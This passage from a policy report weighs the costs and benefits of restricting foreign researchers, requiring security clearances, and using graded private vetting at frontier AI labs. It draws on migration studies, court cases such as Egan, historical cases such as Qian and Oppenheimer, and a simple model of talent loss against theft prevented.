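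Xie and colleagues also counted departures, using the addresses on scientific papers. According to SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of this work, departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. But they had been rising for years, as Chinese universities offered better pay and equipment. In engineering and computer science, the field closest to AI, the number of scientists moving to China each year grew from 77 in 2010 to 196 in 2018 and 298 in 2021. If the average percentage growth from 2010 to 2018 had continued, about 746 people would have moved from 2019 to 2021. Xie and colleagues counted 744. A straight-line projection gives 677, which would leave 67 extra departures, or about 22 a year. The counts for this field are therefore compatible with the initiative having a small effect or none.

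*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) deals better with the problem of trends. It compares changes among people with Chinese names with changes among everyone else over the same years, so that a trend affecting both groups cancels out. In its first source, 129,223 CVs of doctoral students in science and engineering, ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States after 2016, when American politics turned more hostile to China. The fall was steeper among graduates of the best universities. Those who did study in the United States became 4 percent less likely to take their first job there. Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 Chinese students stayed away between 2016 and 2019.

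They then followed 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States and compared them with others who had similar records. The Chinese group's published output fell by about 8 percent relative to the others, and its members were 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. Output fell about as much among researchers with no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses as among those with such ties. It also fell among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in America.

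This is good evidence that suspicion affects people who aren't subject to any rule. It is weaker evidence of what any particular rule would do, because the declines began two years before the China Initiative and reflect a broad political climate, from campaign speeches to visa limits. The CVs came from a website where researchers choose to post them, and these researchers publish more than average. Some scientists counted as having stopped publishing may also have left a university for a company that keeps its results secret, so part of the apparent loss to American science could be a gain for an American lab.

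A study of medical research supports the same conclusion. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder in that field, began asking universities about scientists who might have hidden foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had previously co-authored papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors came from other countries. After the inquiries started, the number of papers by the first group fell by only about 2 percent relative to the second, but citations to its work fell by about 10 percent. Universities had by then disclosed that 214 scientists had been investigated, so most of the first group had never been under investigation.

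China's Covid rules could also have disrupted joint work, although the decline began in 2019. Jia and colleagues also can't tell whether the research got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. They found only suggestive evidence that the affected scientists were more likely to emigrate. The 12 scientists they interviewed mostly described less drastic steps, such as dropping a productive collaboration or changing topic because an error on a disclosure form could ruin them.

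### Visa limits and the June 2026 order

Britta Glennon, who co-wrote the study of Chinese students, provides the best evidence that companies move work abroad when visas run short. She studied multinational firms after the annual cap on H-1B visas fell in 2004. Firms that relied heavily on the visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China, though a frontier lab is unlikely to send its research to China.

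A worldwide ban on access to a lab's models, like the June 2026 order, would remove this option. Glennon's result may therefore understate the harm from a permanent ban, since the obvious way for a researcher to keep doing frontier work would be to join a foreign competitor.

The June order is poor evidence about whether restrictions drive researchers away, because it ended before many people could have found new jobs, let alone moved abroad. Anthropic's total headcount afterwards would not settle the question either, because a company can grow while losing the researchers it most wants to keep.

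Evidence on the effects of recent visa changes consists mostly of warnings and individual cases. Bloomberg Government's *New Chinese Visas to Poach US Tech Talent, House Democrat Warns* (2025) reports that China launched a revamped visa programme in October 2025, as the Trump administration was planning to charge $100,000 for many new H-1B applications. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the top Democrat on the House committee on China, feared that the two changes together would draw technology talent away from the United States. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, names Kai Chen, a ChatGPT developer who moved to Canada, among researchers who left because of green-card denials, funding problems or layoffs. Such cases show that immigration decisions can drive leading researchers away, but not how often this happens.

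### Qian Xuesen

Opponents of restrictions often cite Qian Xuesen, the Chinese rocket scientist whom the United States drove out in the 1950s. Qian came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1936 and earned his doctorate there. In 1943 he helped to draft the first document to use the name "Jet Propulsion Laboratory". He became a permanent resident, held a security clearance and in 1949 applied for citizenship.

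The government revoked Qian's clearance in 1950, partly on the basis of a 1938 Communist Party document that bore his name. He denied taking part in any Communist activity, but decided that under a "cloud of suspicion" he had to leave the country, according to Macmillan's *The American Promise*. Officials then refused to let him go. He spent five years under surveillance and effective house arrest, teaching at Caltech without access to classified work, until the United States released him in 1955 in exchange for American airmen held in China. He then led the programme that built China's Dongfeng missiles and Long March rockets.

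Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)* quotes Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried for years to keep Qian, as saying of his departure, "It was the stupidest thing this country ever did." Kimball thought Qian was not a Communist. If he was right, a security measure created the danger it was supposed to prevent.

It is harder to say how far Qian advanced China's missile programme. Mao had made missiles the country's top aerospace priority, and Erickson (2014) describes an aerospace effort that absorbed foreign technology wherever possible, so China would presumably have built missiles without him, perhaps years later. His case is also famous because of how it turned out. Scientists who lost a clearance and stayed in America, or who went home and achieved little, attract no such attention. Qian's case therefore shows how much damage one wrong decision can do, but not how likely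 that damage is.

*Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) covers 1,165 Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 1945 and 1958, of whom 345 returned to China. A major reason was an association that underground Communist Party members had founded to recruit them. In 1949 and 1950, when it was active, having an average-sized branch nearby raised a graduate's chance of returning in a given year by about eight percentage points, from a usual rate of about 6 percent. Congressional investigations of suspected communists at a graduate's university had no clear effect, although the investigations are a crude measure of how threatened graduates felt. China's recruitment seems to have mattered more to most returnees than American hostility did.

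Returning scientists helped China build its nuclear weapons and satellites. Ten of the 23 people it later honoured for that work had American graduate degrees and had come back between 1949 and 1956. China had few trained scientists then, so each one made an unusually large difference. It has many more now, so another returning AI researcher would probably make less difference.

### Where researchers go

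Students and established scientists seem to choose different destinations. Flynn and colleagues found that the Chinese students who avoided American doctoral programmes went largely to other English-speaking countries, and found no increase in enrolment in China. But among the scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States in 2021, 67 percent went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 percent in 2010. An established scientist can get a laboratory and a senior title there. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University.

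Most of the 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed in America, and at most 13 moved to China, even though those years included the China Initiative and the pandemic. But none of them faced a rule that barred them from their own work, so their decision to stay with American employers does not show what they would do under one.

The harm to the United States when a researcher leaves depends partly on where she goes. If she moves from San Francisco to Beijing, the United States loses her work and a rival gains it. If she moves to London instead, the United States still loses her work, but China gains nothing directly. The loss from a move to Britain or Canada may be smaller still if she joins an American company's office there, or if the country shares its results with the United States.

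China can still benefit when a researcher leaves the United States for an allied country. Donovan describes how Erdal Arıkan, a mathematician whose polar codes became part of 5G mobile technology, went home to Turkey, an American ally, because he lacked American support for his long-term research. Some years later the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei approached him and built on his ideas.

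China works hard to recruit talent from abroad. Just Security notes that a state programme called Qiming has pursued leading researchers even when they have no ties to the country. Khang (2025), testifying for the security company Strider, described a Chinese government roadmap of almost 1,800 technologies to acquire, largely by transferring technology and talent from abroad. Strider matched these technologies to the skills of at least 1.1 million people at the world's 1,000 largest private companies outside China. That figure counts people who might interest China, not people it has approached, and Strider has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously.

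Foreigners have been reluctant to accept offers from China. Neufeld (2024) points out that China still loses more people to emigration than it gains, and that it cannot easily copy America's ability to attract the best foreign scientists. China's political controls put many researchers off, but the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, warns that broad American barriers would partly cancel this disadvantage.

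China does not always make good use of the people it gets, either. The Asia Business Daily's *I Will Never Hire Overseas Returnees* describes Lian, a statistics graduate who lost her American visa under rules aimed at universities linked to the Chinese military. More than 70 state-owned banks and financial firms in China turned her down, and she believed that her time in the United States had hurt her chances. She eventually found a job at a private company. The leading Chinese AI developers are also private, so an experienced lab researcher would probably find work more easily.

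A Chinese researcher who goes home because of American restrictions might be unable to leave again, even if Washington later lifts those restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to America.

The same measures can also hurt China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the China Initiative reduced yearly citations to the first group by 6 percent. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH inquiries grew more slowly in both countries. Flynn and colleagues, however, found no significant fall by 2019 in the output of China-based scientists who relied heavily on American papers. China may suffer much more when its scientists lose American partners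 than when they read fewer American publications. AI labs rarely collaborate with Chinese scientists on their most valuable work, so ending such collaboration would do little to slow China's progress in that work.

### Would lab employees behave like professors?

There are good reasons to doubt that restrictions would drive researchers away from AI labs. Much of the fear in universities came from grant forms on which a mistake could lead to prosecution, and lab employees do not depend on federal grants. They earn far more than professors, sometimes hold valuable shares that they would forfeit by leaving, and can do work that few other places offer. Flynn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the private sector responded to the tensions by working harder. They may have felt a need to prove themselves.

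People who work harder may still want to leave, however, and the best lab researchers have more options than most professors. The steeper decline among graduates of top universities suggests that people with good alternatives are the quickest to take them. A ban on model access would also affect a lab employee more directly than political hostility affects a professor. High pay will persuade many people to tolerate suspicion, but it is less likely to keep a researcher who can no longer do her job.

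Supporters of restrictions also reply that foreign researchers may take know-how home whether or not a rule pushes them out. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, looked at the people behind five papers by DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those later returned to China. If a lab trains a Chinese engineer for five years and she then takes a job in Beijing, the lab has helped a rival more than it would have by refusing to hire her.

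The reply is convincing for people who have not yet joined a lab, since someone whom a rule keeps out never learns the lab's methods. But a lab that suddenly excludes current employees cannot remove what they know, and it gives them a reason to leave and perhaps a grievance. Donovan makes a similar point about federal grants: when an agency turns down a scientist on security grounds, it protects the government's money, but the scientist still has the idea and can take it elsewhere. The risk that Qian's case illustrates is therefore much smaller when a lab restricts new hires than when it purges existing staff.

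Zegart and Johnston also found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers had never left China to study or work. Chinese labs can evidently build strong models with mostly domestic talent. This weakens the claim that sending them more researchers would greatly improve their prospects, and equally the claim that keeping Chinese nationals out of American labs would stop them.

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores and calculated that by December 2026 China's best openly available model was about three months behind the best public models from the American labs. A gap that small makes any slowdown more dangerous, because a delay of a few months would erase a lab's lead. It also limits what a thief can gain, because the secrets behind today's public models will be worth little once China catches up on its own. But the labs' unreleased models, which a spy would want most,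 may be further ahead.

### How much theft a rule would have to prevent

The effects of losing researchers and preventing theft can both be measured in months of progress. Suppose the American frontier labs employ 1,000 researchers in total and their Chinese rivals employ another 1,000. Each side now makes 12 months of progress a year, and its pace rises or falls in proportion to its number of researchers. A rule that drives researchers away leaves the American lead unchanged if it prevents enough theft to slow the Chinese labs by as many months as the departures would otherwise shorten that lead.

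The table compares three rules:

- The broadest bars all foreign persons, who make up half of the researchers. All 500 leave, and so do 4 percent of the other 500, a figure borrowed from the fall in graduates staying in America. A fifth of the leavers join Chinese labs.
- A narrower rule bars 150 Chinese citizens without green cards. They leave along with 10 colleagues of Chinese origin, and two fifths of them join Chinese labs.
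- The narrowest keeps 25 foreign researchers away from one secret project. They stay at their labs but get a fifth less done.

Under the first two rules, the American labs make up half of the lost work by hiring other people.

| | All foreign persons | Chinese citizens without green cards | One secret project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who leave | 520 | 160 | 0 |
| American progress lost each year | 3.1 months | 1.0 month | 2 days |
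| Chinese progress gained each year | 1.2 months | 0.8 months | None |
| Theft the rule must prevent each year | 4.4 months | 1.7 months | 2 days |
| The same, as a share of Chinese progress | 36% | 14% | 0.5% |

The broadest rule would set back the labs it covers by 4.4 months a year. To offset that, it would have to stop thefts that supply more than a third of the Chinese labs' progress, which is unlikely. If employees were behind 40 percent of what China steals, and the barred employees behind half of that, the rule could prevent at most a fifth of all theft. Even if the Chinese labs made progress only by stealing, this would slow them by 2.4 months a year.

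The same assumptions about theft give a closer result for the rule on Chinese citizens. Its benefits would outweigh its harms if theft supplied more than 72 percent of Chinese progress and the rule stopped every theft by the people it barred. That would be a high share for Chinese labs, which publish original methods of their own. Preventing one leak worth nine days of progress every five years would be about enough to justify the project rule.

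These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the American labs could replace 90 percent of the lost work, the broadest rule would need to prevent only 1.9 months of theft a year, most of it to offset the researchers who had gone to China. If nobody went to China but the labs could still replace only half of the work, the figure would be 3.1 months. Both thresholds would double if the people who left were twice as productive as the average researcher.

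The chilling effect matters most for the narrowest rule. Under the broadest rule, the 20 people who leave without being barred add only about five days to the more than four months lost each year. If the project rule also drove away 20 people it didn't bar, the time lost would rise from two days a year to about a week. To keep the loss from a narrow restriction small, a lab has to convince everyone it doesn't cover that it won't be extended to them.

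People such as Leopold Aschenbrenner worry most about a single theft at a decisive moment, rather than a steady flow of leaks. If the labs were three months ahead, a complete theft could erase that lead, and the broadest rule would erase it in about eight months through lost staff. But if the labs' unreleased models were a year ahead, a complete theft could erase 12 months of progress, almost as much as the rule would in three years.

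A temporary restriction looks better on this reasoning. If the government imposed the broadest rule for only three months, while the labs finished an unusually dangerous model, the loss would be about 1.1 months of progress. The rule would be worth it if it lowered the chance of losing a 12-month lead by more than nine percentage points. This assumes that the researchers return when the restriction ends, but some who had moved to China might be unable or unwilling to.

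## What clearances would cost the citizens who qualify

Unlike rules that shut out only foreign researchers, a clearance requirement would also burden American citizens. A citizen who could pass would still have to wait months for a decision, answer questions about her private life and perhaps let officials read her papers before she published them. She would keep her job only as long as the government trusted her. Supporters reply that millions of Americans already work under these conditions, and that a clearance also brings advantages.

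### Who would apply and who would pass

Evidence on how AI specialists feel about clearances is limited. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, asked AI professionals at American companies about working on Pentagon-funded projects. About 38 percent felt positive and nearly 40 percent neutral. Respondents often chose clearance and classification requirements as a drawback, and those who liked the idea of Pentagon work did so more often than those who disliked it. The latter objected mainly to how the Pentagon might use their work. Clearances therefore seem to deter some people who would otherwise be willing.

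Only 4 percent of those invited took part in the survey, and only 76 people answered the question about drawbacks. The survey also concerned projects that an employee could turn down. Someone who would refuse a Pentagon project might still accept a clearance to keep a job she enjoys.

Drug use keeps some young people from applying. In ClearanceJobs' *(Uncleared) and Confused*, a 2023 survey of people aged 18 to 30, 20 percent said they had decided not to apply for a cleared job because of the government's marijuana policy, and 10 percent had withdrawn an application. Most respondents misunderstood the policy or did not know it. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs told Federal News Network that past drug use is "one factor among many and not a career killer". But experts told the Institute for Law & AI, which studied how the government could recruit AI specialists in a crisis, that some agencies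 tolerate almost no past use while others disregard use from several years ago.

Clearance holders still face questions after they are approved. In a case the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals published in 2026, an investigator asked a clearance holder about a cannabis gummy he had eaten at his girlfriend's family's Christmas party. Many Californians would consider this a private matter.

Applicants also have to trust the government to protect what they disclose. In 2015 the government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. If a foreign intelligence service stole similar records on every lab employee, it would learn who had debts and whose relatives lived abroad, and could use that to decide whom to approach first.

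Few applicants are formally denied, although the data are poor. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* reports that the Defense Department's main adjudication office recorded 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021, or 0.22 percent. Those cases include routine checks on people already approved and cases that did not involve clearances. In 2015, the last year for which the government published rates for named intelligence agencies, the CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial applicants and the NSA 6.1 percent. At these rates, the illustrative lab described earlier, with 3,500 citizens, would see between about 8 and 300 denials. The rates exclude people who withdrew or never applied, and the survey on marijuana suggests that they could outnumber those denied.

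Lab employees might be less likely than the average applicant to be denied a clearance for financial problems, since few AI researchers are short of money. Of 486 denials to contractor employees in 2017, 378 cited financial problems, 66 cited drug use and 33 cited foreign influence. Some denials cited several reasons.

The low count for foreign influence does not show that naturalised citizens pass as easily as others, because nobody published how many applicants had close relatives abroad. Such applicants also have fewer ways to improve their chances. A person can pay off a debt or stop using drugs, but a researcher born in China cannot remove the concern about her parents in Shenzhen by changing her behaviour. Jones notes that adjudicators can sometimes manage a risk by approving an applicant on conditions. This option is available for concerns about money, alcohol, drugs, sexual behaviour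 and crime, but not foreign influence.

A lab would lose some recruits to the wait for clearance, whatever the denial rate. CNAS, a defence policy think tank, lists long clearance processes among the obstacles that keep qualified and motivated candidates out of national security jobs (CNAS 2023). Letting new staff start after a preliminary check would reduce this loss.

### Publishing, talking and changing jobs

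Access to classified information limits what a researcher may say, but a background investigation alone does not. People given access to compartmented intelligence make a lifelong promise to submit related writing for official review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the earnings from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had not submitted it for review, even though the government did not argue in that case that the book contained secrets. Pentagon contracts also commonly forbid companies to release even unclassified information about the work without an official's approval.

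How much clearances would hinder research depends on whether the government classifies the work. A lab that used clearances only as a test of trustworthiness could keep publishing as before. If the government classified the lab's training methods, cleared employees could no longer discuss them with uncleared colleagues. That would end many ordinary conversations in a research team like OpenAI's, where roughly half the members are not US persons.

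Los Alamos shows that secret research can still move fast if its researchers can talk to one another. General Groves wanted each scientist on the atomic bomb project to know only what his own job required. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, insisted on a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions discussed the main problems. The laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The same openness probably helped Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, learn about work outside his own job. A modern lab would face the same choice, because compartmentalizing research protects secrets by stopping the exchanges that help researchers solve problems.

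Secrecy can also prevent a discovery from being used while failing to keep it from rivals. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the encryption method now known as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the method independently and published it in the late 1970s, and it became a foundation of internet security.

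OpenAI and Anthropic said in December 2026 that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in encryption, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). If two American companies can find such weaknesses separately, a Chinese one may too. Requiring clearances for AI code-breaking research would be unusual. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and it failed in the 1990s to impose lasting controls on many encryption programs, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

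Open science would lose less than it would have a decade ago, because the labs already keep much of their work secret. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed neither the model's size nor how the company had trained it. In November 2026, Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London employees over legally binding confidentiality rules.

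Safety research is an important exception because labs still publish much of it, and other companies can use the results to make their own models safer. A company can release a finding it has kept confidential whenever it chooses. Once officials classify the finding, the company needs their permission to release it, and an employee who discloses it without that permission may go to prison.

Restrictions on research could also make a lab less attractive to the people it most wants to hire. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020), in *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from leading American universities. Nearly two thirds or more said that professional culture, technical challenges and the ability to pursue their own research interests were each extremely important in a job. Respondents rated government jobs below academia and large companies on all three.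 The survey did not ask about clearances, and a lab with cleared staff could keep its pay, computing power and research culture. Still, the results suggest that good researchers might accept a long questionnaire more readily than a loss of control over their work.

Changing jobs would also become harder. A contractor employee's clearance remains active only while an employer sponsors it and expects the person to need classified access. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a person who goes more than 24 months without access needs a new clearance. An AI researcher who left a lab for a university or a start-up might have to restart the clearance process if she returned three years later. Even people with active clearances can wait weeks or months for another agency to accept those clearances.

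Researchers now move easily between labs, partly because California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. If clearances slowed these moves, labs would compete less for researchers, and new companies would be harder to found. Labs might welcome the slowdown, because fewer departing employees would take their methods to rivals. A rule that made clearances transferable within days would avoid most of the slowdown.

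### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The Supreme Court's leading case on clearances concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington state that repaired submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and his past drinking problems. Every job at the base required approval, so he also lost his job.

Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying him a clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed the proper procedures.

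The court reasoned that deciding whether to grant a clearance means predicting a person's future behaviour, which outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess. Nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and an agency may deny one for reasons unrelated to a person's conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. The court also relied on the President's constitutional authority to control national security information, but said that judges are traditionally reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

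Lower courts have applied the ruling widely. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a woman who had lost her clearance. Another appeals court ruled in 2013 that the board could not review the Defense Department's decisions about employees in sensitive jobs that involved no classified information. A court might treat government vetting of lab staff the same way, but the 2013 case concerned federal employees, and lab staff work for a private company on its own property.

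An employee who challenged a denial could draw support from *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress. It argues that the case was originally about what a statute meant, and that officials have since cited it to claim much broader presidential power. The employee could also claim that the denial violated the Constitution, for example by punishing speech or religion. Courts have disagreed about whether they may hear such claims, and FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes this as a recurring source of confusion.

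If Congress passed a law requiring checks on AI lab employees, it could let judges review the merits of each decision. *Egan* allows Congress to do this, but without that provision an employee would probably have little protection in court.

### Oppenheimer and Krebs

Oppenheimer's case shows how officials can use a clearance in a policy dispute. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his communist associations in 1947 and let him keep his clearance. Two years later he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance, citing both those associations and his opposition to the bomb.

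Oppenheimer's security hearing in the spring of 1954 was unfair. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see some of the evidence. The hearing board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one. Its decision came a day before his consulting contract was due to expire, so the government could have just stopped asking for his advice. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the Energy Department annulled the decision because the process had been flawed.

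In April 2025 President Trump used clearances against a company as well as a person. The memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Krebs, who had led the government's cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election. Among its stated reasons was that he had denied the election was "rigged and stolen", a false claim made by Trump. It also ordered agencies to suspend, pending review, the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. A parallel order against another former official, Miles Taylor, covered people at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025).

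SentinelOne's employees could lose their clearances without having done anything wrong. The direct damage was small because fewer than ten of them held one, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Krebs resigned from the company a week later. Other companies had reason to avoid attention, and the industry went mostly quiet, according to Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025).

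The same order would do far more harm to a lab whose staff all needed clearances to work. If the government suspended the clearances of 3,500 citizens for four weeks, the lab would lose about 270 person-years of work, even if they all later passed the review. The threat alone might make the lab give way in a dispute. Anthropic has already had a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon has cited the company's foreign staff as a security concern.

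Clearances would add to powers the government already has. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and used export law to make the company withdraw two models. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after secret reviews, and likens the arrangement in some ways to "a secret regulatory regime". A company can ask a judge to examine a supply-chain label, as Anthropic did, but *Egan* makes it much harder to contest the reasons for a clearance decision.

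A president who used clearances to punish a lab might lose in court. In May 2025 a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie as unconstitutional retaliation. The order had directed agencies to suspend the clearances of the firm's lawyers. The government appealed. A lab could lose months of work before winning such a case.

Clearances would also make it riskier for employees to report wrongdoing. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). People dismissed in this way can now apply to a competitor, but if every lab required clearances, the dismissal could count against them there too. Companies must report damaging information about their cleared staff to the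 government, and the clearance guidelines treat mishandling a company's confidential information as a concern. An employee who gave internal documents to a journalist could become unable to work at any lab.

Federal law forbids officials from using clearance decisions to punish people for certain lawful disclosures, such as reporting a legal violation to an inspector general. Congress wrote these protections mainly for people who expose wrongdoing in government, and would have to extend them to cover an AI lab employee who warned regulators or the public about a dangerous model.

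### What a clearance gives its holder

Clearances let the government tell companies more about the threats they face. The NSA said foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It can give anyone a general warning like this, but if it knows which employee a foreign service plans to approach, it may be unable to tell an uncleared security manager without revealing a secret source.

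This is a good reason to clear a lab's senior managers and security staff, but it does not require clearing everyone. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for selected people at companies that run critical infrastructure, so they can receive classified warnings.

Cleared researchers can also work on problems that the government cannot describe in public, such as defending military networks or testing whether a model reveals nuclear secrets. They would be especially useful in an emergency, because even fast routes into government service routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute recommends clearing a reserve of experts in advance, much like the one the June 2026 memorandum directed officials to start creating. Researchers could keep their ordinary jobs, so the government could get their help without requiring clearances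 across the labs.

In defence work, a clearance can raise a person's pay because the employer avoids a long wait for a new one. In a 2026 ClearanceJobs survey, 43 percent of recruiters said cleared candidates turned down offers because they wanted more money. This suggests these candidates can bargain, but it does not measure how much a clearance adds to their pay. The benefit would probably be small for AI researchers, who already earn far more than most cleared workers. A clearance would also not set them apart if all their colleagues had one.

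The appeal procedure is a more substantial advantage. It exists partly because William Greene, an engineer at a defence contractor, lost his clearance and his job in the 1950s on the word of informants he could not question. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that neither Congress nor the President had authorised revoking clearances in this way, and President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractor employees better protection.

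Today a contractor employee who faces a denial normally receives a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with a lawyer present. The employee can call and question witnesses and appeal to a separate board. The Defense Department publishes its decisions without naming the applicants, which lets others see how officials apply the rules. In one 2025 decision from the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, an applicant submitted drug tests and a signed promise to stay away from drugs, but declined to say whether he had used marijuana since October 2022.

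A candidate who fails a company's own background check has fewer rights than one who is denied a clearance. She can usually see an outside firm's report and dispute mistakes in it, but she cannot make the company hold a hearing, explain how it weighed the facts or reconsider. A researcher wrongly suspected of foreign ties might therefore have a better chance of clearing her name with the government than with an employer that quietly hired someone else.

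The government's procedure for clearance cases has serious gaps. An employee can lose access while the case is still open, and an agency head can withhold parts of the procedure by certifying that providing them would harm national security. If every lab requires a clearance, someone who loses it cannot work at any of them until the government reverses its decision, whereas a candidate rejected by one lab can apply to another.

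## Graded vetting without clearances

A lab can also vet its own people, looking most closely at those who could do the most harm. Under this graded vetting, reviewers might spend an hour screening a salesperson and more than a week screening an engineer who can copy a model's weights. Reviewers look mainly at what people have done and whom they deal with. Citizenship still matters where export law requires a licence, but it does not decide the outcome by itself.

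### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have long used technology control plans to manage foreign staff in this way. In a July 2026 Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel argue that every frontier lab with foreign employees who might access controlled information should have such a plan. Export officials look for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At a chip company, that might mean a locked design room, a restricted folder, a list of people who may open it and a yearly check that nobody else has opened it.

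A chip company can record who opened a file, but an AI lab's internal models can produce controlled information that no file contains. The article therefore recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These logs would deter misuse, help the lab find violations and provide evidence if it reports one to the government. They would also contain much of the lab's unpublished research, so the lab would have to protect them almost as carefully as the models.

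### Who gets which check

The Just Security proposal has three levels of vetting. For most employees, the lab would check only their citizenship or immigration status and whether their names appear on government lists of restricted people. It would also review the foreign contacts of employees who use unreleased models or test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities. The lab would most closely vet the few people who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards, adapting the government's clearance guidelines, using a detailed questionnaire and continuing to check them after approval.

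The review of foreign contacts uses the "substantive contacts" test from the arms-export rules, which covers travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens. An American with an undisclosed consulting contract in Shenzhen would face harder questions than a Chinese colleague who has no business ties there and has not been back since university.

The proposal has no separate level for people who know valuable training methods. Most of them probably use unreleased models in their work, so the middle level would cover them, but a lab should say so explicitly.

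The draft SL5 standard is much stricter, because it aims to stop the most capable state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's long questionnaire, and the top two levels add interviews with the employee and with referees. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level also requires notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions after employees leave the company, some of which may be unenforceable in California.

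The lab would repeat its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, a small difference given how much more harm a weights custodian could do. The design relies more on graded access than on graded screening. Any operation on weights needs two people's approval, including at least one custodian's, and two authorised people must be present in the protected areas at all times. A spy who passed the screening would therefore need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

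Thiergart and colleagues call their top level a "clearance", although it involves no government finding. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also recommends "clearance-like systems" outside the government's classified programmes. It suggests that officials give labs unclassified information about how foreign states target their staff. A private reviewer who knows that a foreign service poses as a recruitment firm, for example, can ask better questions without seeing intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough against foreign states, or whether labs will need government help of the kind that the June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, allows.

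The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, includes background checks in its guidance for the most advanced models. It was drafted on the assumption that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs agrees to run checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. It also agrees to limit how many people can reach the weights directly, review their authorisations at least every six months and periodically test the integrity of its staff.

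The European clause on background checks does not specify how thorough they must be or mention nationality, so a lab could satisfy it with a fairly light check. It also covers access to weights but not knowledge of training methods. The contractors who misused Anthropic's models in April 2026 could query the models without having access to the weights, so the clause might not have covered them.

### Vetting at pathogen laboratories and nuclear plants

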